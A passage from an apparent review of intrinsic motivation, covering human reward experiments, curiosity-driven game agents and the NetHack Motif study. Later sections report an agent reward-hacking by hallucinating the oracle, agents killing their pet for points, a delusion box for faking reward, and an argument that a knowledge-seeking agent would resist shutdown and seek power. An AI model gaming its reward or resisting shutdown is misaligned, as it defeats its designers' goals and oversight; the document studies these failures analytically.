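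Deci and his colleagues are right about the boring tasks if the question is whether rewards destroy interest, because people can't lose an interest they never had. They are also right about the timing, since someone solving a puzzle for a dollar may or may not be enjoying it. The outliers matter too, because when the size of an effect depends on the kind of reward, the results furthest from the average may reveal this. But Cameron and Pierce's approach is closer to the problem many teachers have, since a class that hates long division has no interest in it to protect. It is also a little uncomfortable that Deci and his colleagues decided which experiments counted in a test of their own theory, although they published a table of every study so that others could check their decisions.

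In the table above, people's behaviour changed more than twice as much as their stated interest after they were rewarded for working on a task. This difference is easy to miss in the argument over outliers. Perhaps people are bad at reporting their interest, or reluctant to tell an experimenter that the puzzles have become dull. Or perhaps they stopped for a reason other than lost interest.

### Lost interest, or a rest

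Indranil Goswami tested the last possibility. He thought that people who have worked hard for a reward may want a break, and that most laboratory studies ended too soon to see them return to the task. In his experiments, people chose 30 times between solving a short arithmetic problem and watching a funny advertisement. The first eight choices were unpaid. In the next round of ten, some people could earn five cents for each correct answer, and the last twelve choices were unpaid again. The paid group knew in advance that the offer would last only one round, so its end should not have disappointed them.

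The first experiment produced usable results from 77 people. During the paid round, the people who could earn money chose arithmetic 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the others. On the first choice after the money stopped, 53 per cent of the paid group chose arithmetic, compared with 72 per cent of the unpaid group, as Deci would have predicted. But over the whole last round, the two groups were almost identical, at 66 and 65 per cent.

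Goswami then pooled ten of his experiments, with 1,098 people, and found the same brief dip. Afterwards, the paid group did slightly more arithmetic than it had at the beginning. At the end, it also reported more interest in the problems than the unpaid group, 5.97 against 5.59 on a nine-point scale. If the money had spoiled the task, the paid group should have reported less interest.

He also looked for cases where the theories' predictions differ. If the dip occurs because a reward feels controlling, or because it leads people to think they worked for the reward rather than for enjoyment, a larger reward should deepen the dip. If people only want a rest they feel they have earned, a larger reward might shrink the dip by making the effort seem better repaid. The published version, *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), reports that larger rewards and easier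 problems both reduced the dip.

This is good evidence that some of what psychologists have called crowding out is people resting after paid work, especially in experiments that measure free choice immediately afterwards. Deci introduced this design in 1972, and many others adopted it. But Goswami overstates the case when he says that earlier laboratory work on adults looked only at behaviour immediately after the reward, because the final session in Deci's original experiment was at least a day after the paid one. Rest also can't explain the nursery drawing result, since children don't need several days to recover from a drawing session.

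### Cookies and a street festival

Economists have mostly asked whether pay harms the work itself. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce used cookie tasting as the enjoyable task in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* Before running their experiment, they reviewed more than 100 earlier tests. In an interview with Brigitte Madrian, a former editor of an economics journal, Constança Esteves-Sorenson said that the typical sample was 15 people and that none of the tests reported time spent, output and productivity together. Madrian shows why the omission matters in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time appears less interested if the experimenter measures time spent, but more productive if the experimenter measures puzzles per minute.

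The volunteers in the cookie experiment signed up for what they thought was market research, tasting and rating cookies in return for more cookies. In the first of two sessions, one group learned that it would get 75 cents for each cookie it tasted and rated. At the start of the second session, it learned that the pay had ended. Another group was never paid. In the first session, the paid tasters rated 62 per cent more cookies than the unpaid ones and worked 29 per cent faster. In the second session, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. They spent a little less time on the task, but that difference was not statistically significant. A third group, which knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid, also did no worse than the unpaid tasters.

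Esteves-Sorenson and Broce conclude that a standard economic model, in which people work more when paid and return to normal afterwards, fits the data better than crowding out. However, they saw signs that the formerly paid tasters rated the cookies more carelessly. They suggest that people who expect pay and don't get it may lose morale or retaliate, and that this may explain some earlier findings. Deci's students were in a similar position when they came for a third session and heard that there was no more money, but the nursery children received everything they had been promised.

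Fullness can't explain why the cookie experiment found no drop. People who had eaten 62 per cent more cookies in the first session would be expected to want fewer in the second, which would have looked like crowding out. The task is a better reason for doubt. Eating a cookie gives people little sense of skill or independence, so according to cognitive evaluation theory there was less for the money to damage than there is with a puzzle. The careless ratings also show why Deci's headline-writing study is hard to interpret, because people can work faster by taking less care.

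Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, found the opposite result among people doing an ordinary paid job. A start-up had hired 39 workers at $18 an hour to promote a mobile payment service at a street festival by persuading visitors to text the company. For one hour, 20 of them could earn an extra $5 for each text, a large bonus for that kind of work. They brought in more texts than the other 19 during that hour, but afterward their output gradually fell, eventually below that of the workers who had never had the bonus.

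Huffman and Bognanno asked the workers afterwards about tiredness, the obvious explanation, and found little sign of it. Some workers said their motivation had dropped, and a minority said it had risen. The study's weak point is that the two groups worked at different ends of the festival, to keep them from hearing about each other's pay. The figures would look the same if visitors near one end had become harder to approach late in the afternoon. Huffman and Bognanno consider this unlikely, since about 60,000 people attended and only 39 workers were there to talk to them.

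In the laboratory study *Gender differences in motivational crowding out of work performance*, Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) paid people for each unit of work and then switched them to a single fixed payment. Performance also fell here, mostly because some of the men cut their effort sharply. The women worked as well as before, and men who had never been paid by the unit showed no such drop.

The mixed results suggest that crowding out occurs for some people and some tasks, but less reliably than the early experiments implied. Small samples probably exaggerated the effect. Esteves-Sorenson mentions a large project that repeated published psychology studies with bigger samples, where only 36% of the findings held up.

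*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues, examines whether interest improves the work, which is a separate question from whether rewards spoil interest. It combines 183 samples and more than 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and sport. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation with performance of between 0.21 and 0.45, whether or not there were incentives. It was the better predictor of quality, and incentives were the better predictor of quantity. When rewards depended directly on performance, intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly, as one would expect if people had begun to work for the reward. These are correlations, and good performance may itself increase motivation, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at. Still, they suggest that intrinsic motivation and incentives are compatible.

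### Enjoying a task and wanting power

These experiments tested whether people carry on with an activity after a reward stops, so none of them shows that people can learn without reward. Deci never denied that money gets people to work while it is on offer. Most of the experiments hardly measured learning. The study of headline writers comes closest to showing learning without reward, because the unpaid writers kept getting faster, but it had only eight participants.

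There is also some evidence that unpaid activity produces a reward in the brain. Kou Murayama and his colleagues had people play a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Some were paid according to their success, and the others received a similar sum as a surprise. In both groups, succeeding produced more activity than failing in the striatum and midbrain, areas that respond to rewards. In a second session without pay, this activity was weaker in the people who had played for money, and people who showed less of it spent less of their free time on the game. A person who plays for fun may therefore still have a learning signal that works much like a reward. This supports the signal claim, and it means that the psychologists' term "intrinsic" should not be read as "without reward".

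The experiments are more informative about what people come to pursue. A student who puts down the puzzle when the payments stop was probably working partly for the money by then. If so, a reward can lead someone who was absorbed in a task to do it for the reward, at least for a while. This is evidence that reward-seeking can result from how a learner is rewarded and need not be present from the start. How a reward is presented also seems to matter, as well as its size, and the same point comes up again with language models.

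But wanting a dollar for a puzzle is very different from having an acquisitive drive. Deci did not give the students a chance to hoard puzzles, bargain for a higher rate or take over the budget, so we can't tell whether payment made them greedier. We also can't tell whether the students who did puzzles for fun were less interested in money or power than anyone else. To find out, researchers would have to measure something these experiments left out, such as how much people take from a common pool when nobody stops them. Psychologists have separate methods for studying materialism and the desire for power, and the time students spent on Soma doesn't measure either.

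Intrinsic motivation describes how a person relates to an activity, and the activity can be anything, so intrinsically motivated people are not necessarily harmless. Someone who chairs committees because she loves being in charge is intrinsically motivated and seeks power for its own sake. A cellist who plays only for the fee, on the other hand, may have no wish to control anybody. An enthusiast can also seek power as a means, like an amateur astronomer who joins the town council to get the street lights turned off.

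The need for autonomy looks more relevant to the acquisition claim. Deci and Ryan's broader theory, self-determination theory, holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships, and that people suffer without them. If that is right, all human learners do want something, including control over their own actions, though it may not take much to provide that control. In one experiment, children between four and six ate more vegetables when they could choose which vegetable to have. A person whose choices are under constant threat from others might well want power to protect them, but that desire would be largely a response to the threat.

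## Game-playing agents rewarded only for curiosity

A programmer who wants a curious agent has to express curiosity as a numerical reward that the agent can receive at every step. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, describes an agent with a controller that chooses actions and a world model that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. His first idea was to reward the controller whenever the world model got a prediction wrong. The controller would then learn to bring about situations that the model predicted badly. As the model trained on those situations, its errors would shrink, and so would the reward. Schmidhuber called this boredom, and it pushes the controller towards something else that the model can't yet predict.

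Schmidhuber's test worlds were tiny. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to video games, where the agent sees only pixels. Errors in predicting pixels make a poor curiosity reward. If an agent watches a tree in a breeze, for example, its model can't predict where each leaf will be, so the errors stay high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching leaves that have no effect on it.

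Pathak and colleagues wanted a summary of the screen that would keep what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as an oncoming car, and leave out the rest. To get one, they trained a network to look at two successive screens and identify which action the agent had taken in between. Leaves don't help with that task, so training gives the network no reason to encode them. A second network takes the summary of the current screen and the chosen action, and predicts the summary of the next screen. The reward is

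rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ is the true summary of the next screen, written as a list of numbers, φ̂ is the predicted one, and η sets the scale. Suppose the summary has only two numbers, the prediction is (3, 1) and the truth is (1, 2). The squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5, and with η at 0.2 the agent receives 0.5.

In a maze from the game Doom, the agent earned a point only for finding a vest at least 350 steps away. An agent without a curiosity bonus never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time in 66 per cent of training runs. In an easier version of the maze, Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the screen with static. The curious agent still got a perfect score, but an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse. In Super Mario Bros., they removed the game's own rewards, and the agent still got through more than 30 per cent of the first level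 using curiosity alone. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It always fell in, so it never received any reward from the far side.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

The following year, a larger team that included Pathak trained agents using only curiosity as a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested these agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They recorded the scores but never gave them to the agents. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it would have revealed part of the task. In a game like Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well just by making each game last.

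The curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Breakout suited them because each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next screen harder to predict. With more computing power, the agent playing Mario reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the software running the game malfunctioned.

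Random play is easy to beat, though, and in about a quarter of the games the curious agents failed to beat it. In some, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers arrange them to lead players from one new thing to the next. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the scores about learning in general, because few settings outside games are arranged that way.

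### The television problem

Schmidhuber had already seen that rewarding prediction errors goes wrong when part of the world is random. The standard example is a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the errors never shrink and the agent can earn reward by watching forever. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal reliably after long training. Features like Pathak's can filter out motion the agent doesn't affect, such as moving leaves, but they didn't prevent the slowdown because the agent's own action changed the picture.

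To remedy this, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the model's predictions, which researchers now call learning progress. Suppose the model's error on the static is 10 both before and after a training step, while its error on an unfamiliar corridor falls from 6 to 4. Rewarding error gives the agent 10 for the static and 6 for the corridor, whereas rewarding progress gives it 0 and 2. The agent also earns no progress reward for a corridor the model already predicts perfectly. In his implementation, a separate network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the controller earned reward when that estimate improved. He tested it in a world of 100 states, some of them random. The model's errors on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random.

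Learning progress is hard to measure in a large world because it requires comparing the model before and after each experience. Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no practical way to do it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* by using two networks that each take the current screen as input. The first has random settings that never change, so it turns each screen into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. Its error is low on familiar screens and high on new ones, and the agent receives that error as a bonus. Because the right answer for a given screen is always the same, the agent gets no bonus merely because a coin toss or channel change makes the next screen uncertain.

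The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with 24 connected rooms per level in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received both the score and the new bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for humans. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without a bonus and only 400 with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not reliably predict which room it would be in next. The agent rewarded for prediction errors could keep earning its bonus there, and it spent its time going back and forth between two rooms.

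The method helped much less in some other games. In Pitfall! it scored no points, whereas people average 6,464. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same stronger agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, an older bonus based on estimated visit counts did as well as the newer ones, which suggests that some of the apparent progress had come from better learning algorithms.

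Research has moved on since these results. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, using novelty bonuses among other methods. Researchers are still working on the television problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a new reward for improvement in the world model and tests it on a grid where half the cells show a fixed pattern and the other half show new noise at every visit. Other researchers study curiosity in language-model agents or ask whether a capable agent needs a bonus at all.

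### Why a limited learner gains from a bonus

It may seem odd that an agent could do better at a task by learning from a reward for something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by separating reward from fitness. Fitness is what evolution or a designer is selecting for, and reward is what the agent learns from. For a given kind of agent and range of environments, the best reward function is

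r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is its fitness over that life, and E is the average over environments. Under this definition, the best reward can differ from fitness.

In one of their simulations, a bird looks for worms in three short corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. A bird rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function the researchers found, the bird ate 408.7. That function put far more weight on a novelty bonus (0.989) than on eating (0.147). The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It was 0 for an immediate repetition and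 0.9 for a repetition after ten steps.

The bird rewarded only for eating failed because it planned with a model that treated its current observation as all the relevant information, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. With the bonus, the bird moved on to the next corridor. In another simulation, boxes contained no food during the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes slightly more rewarding than doing nothing, so the agent had already learned to open them by the time food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less.

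Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor memory. This is a good reason to give some learners a curiosity bonus, but it also implies that a less limited learner might manage without one.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. The agent received no bonus for exploring and always took the action with the highest estimated value, but it could look back over a long record of its own choices and winnings. When the same machines stayed in place for 30 rounds on average, it scored 0.70 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and knowing the odds scores 1. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to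 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, and to about zero when the researchers cut its memory to a few rounds. Exploring helps only if the information will be useful later and the agent can remember it.

The agent still explored the slot machines when its training ignored later rounds, which Rentschler and Roberts had not expected. They suspect that its estimates vary with its recent history in a way that imitates Thompson sampling, but they have not shown this. In a second task, crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, the agent's score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 when its training ignored later attempts.

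The paper's title slightly overstates the result. The training data came from random actions, and each test began with a record of more random actions, so the agent learned to explore with help from exploration the researchers supplied. The slot machines are also an easy case, because an unfamiliar machine may well pay out. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023), agents trained on total reward learn not to explore when exploring means giving up reward early on, and a separate policy trained only to explore does much better. So a learner can acquire exploration as a means to reward, at least when the environment repeats itself and exploring sacrifices little reward. In harder cases, a bonus for exploring still seems to help.

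### Staying alive because a restart is dull

Many of the curious game players learned to stay alive, although nobody rewarded them for it. In the large-scale study, death sent the agent back to the start of the game, a place it had seen so often that it could predict almost everything there. Dying therefore reduced its future reward. Pathak's Mario agent learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably for the same reason. This is a small, clear case of the pattern Hinton described, except that these agents didn't have to realise that survival was useful. Training strengthened the actions that led to more reward, and those actions happened to keep Mario alive.

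The curiosity reward did not give the agents a general drive for self-preservation. If each death had led to a new level, the same reward would have trained them to die. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the random-network bonus first collected all the points they could reliably get, then began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think that dangerous positions stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agents rarely experienced them.

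In a version of the experiment without the score, the agents picked up keys, because keys open doors to unseen rooms, and one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms. But they didn't go on collecting for its own sake. Handling a familiar object earned almost no reward, so their scores rose while objects were new and fell once they were familiar. An agent that earned a point for every pebble it collected would have no such reason to stop. However, a curiosity bonus runs out only for what the agent already knows, so in a large enough world it could keep rewarding expansion into new territory.

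The agents also failed to finish the first level in most runs because they didn't save their keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the player must keep two for a pair of doors at the end. Agents rewarded with both the score and the bonus usually used their keys on the doors that were easiest to find, which gave an immediate reward. A more capable agent would have kept more keys, at least until it reached the last room. These agents' failure to hoard may therefore have more to do with poor planning than with curiosity.

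### Agents that seek knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) defined an ideal agent whose only goal is to explore its world as fully as possible. The same year, Ring and Orseau compared it with other ideal agents that had access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. A reward-maximising agent could use the box to receive the maximum reward at every step, which is more than it could expect from the real world. An agent that aimed to predict correctly could feed itself a signal it could always predict. Ring and Orseau argued that both of these agents would use the box, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not do so consistently.

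In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward but can't learn from a signal it wrote itself, because it already knows what the signal will be. This is an advantage of learning over reward as a goal, although *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

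Orseau admitted that the first knowledge-seeking agent might stare at a detuned television forever, since it counted noise as information. A later version, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013), counts only changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It expects heads 75 per cent of the time, so the next toss carries an average of 0.81 bits of surprise. Of that, 0.5 bits come from the even chance that the coin is fair and lands randomly, and the other 0.31 bits are information about which coin it is. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, each toss still carries a full bit of surprise but no information about the coin, so the agent has no reason to keep tossing.

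This advantage has a drawback, because an agent that doesn't retreat into a delusion box keeps acting on the world. Orseau also said that a knowledge-seeking agent would assign no value to a trap where its observations were the same whatever it did. Being switched off seems much like such a trap. If so, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. It would also have uses for laboratories, telescopes and electricity. Orseau doesn't claim this in his papers, but such instrumental power-seeking follows fairly directly from the goal.

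Exploration can also destroy an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that learn from reward and are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. They prove that if permanent near-perfect reward is unavailable, then for any event, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

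The proof depends on the guarantee that the agent will do well in every possible world. Suppose the agent has jumped off a roof ten times and decided never to do it again. In some possible world consistent with everything it has seen, the eleventh jump brings perfect reward forever. To do well in that world too, the agent has to jump again, and the same reasoning applies after the eleventh jump. If each attempt at an action carries a risk of destruction of at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent.

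A sensible agent would give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that weighs the likely benefits of exploring against the downsides may decide to stop exploring. They also design an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a human pilot in a flying task. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. It relies on the mentor less and less, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Because this agent can learn what it needs without investigating everything itself, the design suggests that competence doesn't require boundless curiosity.

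### Would a maximally curious AI preserve humanity?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be good for people. He said an AI that tried above all to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

Finding something interesting is a poor reason for an agent to leave it alone. The curious agents in Breakout knocked down the wall of bricks because a broken wall is harder to predict than a whole one. Biologists are curious about mice, and their experiments often harm the mice. An information-seeking agent that plans ahead should still count human extinction as a loss, since it could never run another experiment on humans.

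The AI's treatment of people also depends on what the curiosity reward measures. An AI rewarded for surprise would get more reward from a television than from a person. If the reward measures learning, people become less rewarding as the AI comes to understand them, and they compete with everything else it could study using the same land and energy. The AI might decide that a small population and a good archive were enough. Cohen and colleagues' theorem raises a further difficulty. It implies that an agent exploring as thoroughly as they assume would eventually cause any event it could observe, including the end of humanity, unless it lost the power to do so. No real system will explore quite so thoroughly, but making an AI "maximally" curious would move it in that direction.

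Musk's argument also assumes that training an AI with a curiosity reward would make it pursue understanding. Turner points out that, in general, a system can learn from a reward without aiming at it. The experiments with game-playing agents don't show whether the agents aimed at new rooms or at the bonus for entering them, because the agents never had to choose between the two.

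## A NetHack agent given two rewards at once

Paying people to do a task sometimes leaves them less interested in it than if they had never been paid. Whether this can happen to an artificial agent depends on where its interest in the task comes from.

Suppose an agent has learned that a task is worth 1 and that resting is worth 0.8, so it does the task. A programmer then adds a payment of 2, and the agent's estimate of the task climbs to 3. When the payment stops, each try brings only 1 again. A simple agent corrects its estimate by moving it part of the way towards what it has just received:

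V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the estimate, r is the latest reward and α is the step size. With α at 0.1, the estimate drops from 3 to 2.8 after one try without the extrinsic reward, to about 1.7 after ten and to about 1.24 after twenty. It approaches 1 but never goes below it, so the agent never comes to prefer resting. Plain reward maximisation produces no crowding out because the two rewards add up, and removing one leaves the other unchanged.

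Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated an agent whose reward stops. The agent moved around a small grid, where it lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward and received 0.4 from a simulated caregiver whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent soon stopped going to the square. The agent had no reason to visit the square before the caregiver came, so it had returned to its original behavior, even though this looks like lost interest.

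A second agent also trained an internal model to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it used those predictions as its reward after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. Here an outside reward created a lasting interest, which is the opposite of crowding out. But the internal model had to be accurate. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square.

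### Interest that wears out

The result changes if the task's only appeal is its novelty. Suppose an agent receives a curiosity bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has tried the task, and resting is worth 0.4. After 4 tries the bonus is 0.5, so an agent with no other reward still chooses the task. A second agent gets an extra reward of 2 for each try and keeps going for 100 tries, by which time the bonus is 0.1. When the extra reward stops, the agent rests. An experimenter who timed both agents would conclude that the extra reward had reduced the second agent's interest, but the bonus fell only because that agent had tried the task more often.

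The agent's loss of interest is satiation, not the loss of autonomy that psychologists describe. The extrinsic reward reduced its interest only by making it practise more. An agent that made 100 tries without that reward would lose just as much interest, and an extrinsic reward that didn't change the number of tries wouldn't reduce interest at all. The number of tries can't explain why praise containing the word "should" reduced people's interest, or why the paid cookie tasters showed no drop in interest afterwards.

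Many designers want this kind of satiation, which Schmidhuber called boredom. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller, 2013) used such a fading reward to try to reproduce Deci's findings in a simulation. The agent had a planner, which used a model of a room, and a habit system, which stored only which actions had led to reward. The planner received an intrinsic reward whenever its model changed. The room contained a box that started music, another that stopped it, a light switch and a toy monkey that did nothing. Every action brought a small penalty except doing nothing, which brought a tiny reward.

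One version of the agent also earned a reward for getting the music on and the lights off. When Boedecker and colleagues took that reward away, the agent's activity fell sharply, while an agent that had never received it stayed active for much longer. The reward had let the habit system take over and repeat one route, so the planner's model of that route was already accurate and there was nothing left to learn there. Other parts of the room were less familiar, but the planner counted only what it could learn from its next action. When they let it count what it could learn from later actions too, the drop became much smaller. They preferred the short-sighted version because it matched the human data better, so the simulation shows one way crowding out could arise but doesn't independently confirm it.

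Rewards also did a different kind of harm in the same simulation. The agent penalized time spent planning more heavily when it expected more reward. When the researchers fixed its expectations at the maximum, it planned less and never solved the harder of two tasks. This harm doesn't require a loss of interest, and it is a little like what happened with Harlow's monkeys, which made more mistakes once there was a raisin in the puzzle.

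### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

Two rewards can also interfere with each other while an agent is receiving both. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Motif* using NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects useful objects. The game generates a new dungeon each time and displays a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of screens, for example to report that a door has opened or that the player has killed a newt.

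The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small network to give each message a number r that fit the answers, using the rule

P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

For example, if the first message has a value of 2 and the second has a value of 1, then under the rule Llama 2 should prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time. These values became the agent's intrinsic reward, although they were based on a language model's judgements and not on the agent's own experience. The researchers set the lower half of the values to zero and divided the rest by N³, where N is how often the message had appeared in the current game. A message's second appearance therefore earned an eighth of the reward of its first. Without this division, the agent got stuck trying to use weapons and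 armour that its controls didn't let it use. The count restarts with each game, so the agent's interest does too, which avoids the permanent satiation in the 1/√N example.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a weighted sum as a common way to combine an intrinsic reward with a task reward. Klissarov and colleagues combined the two this way for their NetHack agent, and also trained agents on each reward alone. The agent trained only on the intrinsic reward got a higher game score than the agent trained only on the score, and the agent trained on both scored highest.

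The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon, where each new level brought points and more dangerous monsters. The agent with only the intrinsic reward lived longer and killed more monsters. Adding a second reward helped on this task, because the agent with both used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, though it died sooner. Llama 2 also preferred messages about events that usually lead to progress, such as a door opening, so the agent got a reward long before it reached whatever was behind the door.

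The score was a poor measure of what most players would want. Agents trained on it killed their own pet in 99.4 per cent of games, because this earned points and stopped the pet from taking kills that would have earned the agent more. With the intrinsic reward, the figure averaged 33.4 per cent, though it varied a lot between runs.

The researchers could make the agent more acquisitive by changing the instructions to Llama 2. When they told it to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected 106 per cent more gold than one trained using instructions that gave no hints about the game. An instruction to prefer combat increased kills by 150 per cent. The first agent gathered resources because the researchers had asked for a reward that favoured gold, similar to the pebble-collecting signal in "Reward is enough".

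### Finding the oracle by hallucinating it

In another task, the agent earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this without learning from human play. The agent with both rewards succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but the researchers watched it play and found that it almost never left the first level.

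The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the player is hallucinating, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures. The agent then had to find a monster and not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle, and the program that checked for success would register a win.

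Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. They define it as bad behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards that each lead to good behaviour when optimised separately. The agent trained on the task reward alone did not learn the trick. The researchers think the intrinsic reward gave the agent trained on both rewards new abilities that let it exploit a weakness in the task reward.

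That explanation is convincing, but the name may suggest more than the experiment supports. The task reward was faulty from the start because it was given for anything that looked like the oracle. An agent with only that reward behaved acceptably because it was too weak to make progress, and a stronger one might have found the same trick without help. The experiment does show that testing each reward separately can miss a fault that becomes important once the agent is more capable.

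When the researchers changed the task so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent with both rewards still found the real oracle, though less often. So training with these two rewards could produce the intended behaviour, and hallucinating was apparently an easier way to earn reward. The wording of the instructions to Llama 2 also affected the agent's behaviour. A new version meant nearly the same thing but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which showed improvement and invited comments on uncertainty. The agent trained with that version went down the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended. On the game-score task, the new wording made no significant difference, perhaps because there are many more ways to score points than to find an oracle.

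The task reward displaced some of the behavior that the intrinsic reward encourages. The intrinsic reward encourages agents to go deeper, but in the oracle task the agent stayed on the upper levels. This differs from crowding out in the psychologists' sense, because the agent kept its intrinsic reward and the researchers did not withdraw the task reward to see what it would do next. The researchers had multiplied the task reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1, so one success was worth 500 points, compared with roughly a tenth of a point for a promising new message. With these weights, the agent could give up a lot of exploration for a slightly better chance of success.

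The hallucination also resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the agent changed what it saw instead of the world. But as Turner's argument implies, this doesn't show that the agent wanted the reward.

### Keeping one reward from distorting the other

Researchers have tried to add intrinsic rewards without changing which behaviour is best for the task. The classic method, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that might represent how promising it is, and the agent's extra reward for moving from s to a new state s′ is

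F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the simplest case, where γ is 1, an agent that goes from a room with potential 0 to rooms with potentials 3 and 5 and then back to the first room earns extra rewards of 3, 2 and −5. These sum to zero, so the agent gains no extra reward by walking in circles. If every route ends at the same potential, the extra reward also adds the same total to each one, so the best route stays the same.

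Most curiosity bonuses don't fit this formula because they depend on what the agent has already seen. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts them into a form that does. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and a deduction at the end of the episode cancels them all. This worked in small test worlds, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent using this method never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. The deduction has to be large enough to cancel the early bonuses after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, which overwhelms everything else the agent could learn.

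They also tried fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus disappeared and did not recover, so it still depended on the intrinsic reward to do the task. Their own method adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise change which actions are better for the task, according to the agent's current estimates. The best version, which phased in these adjustments, scored higher than using an ordinary curiosity bonus.

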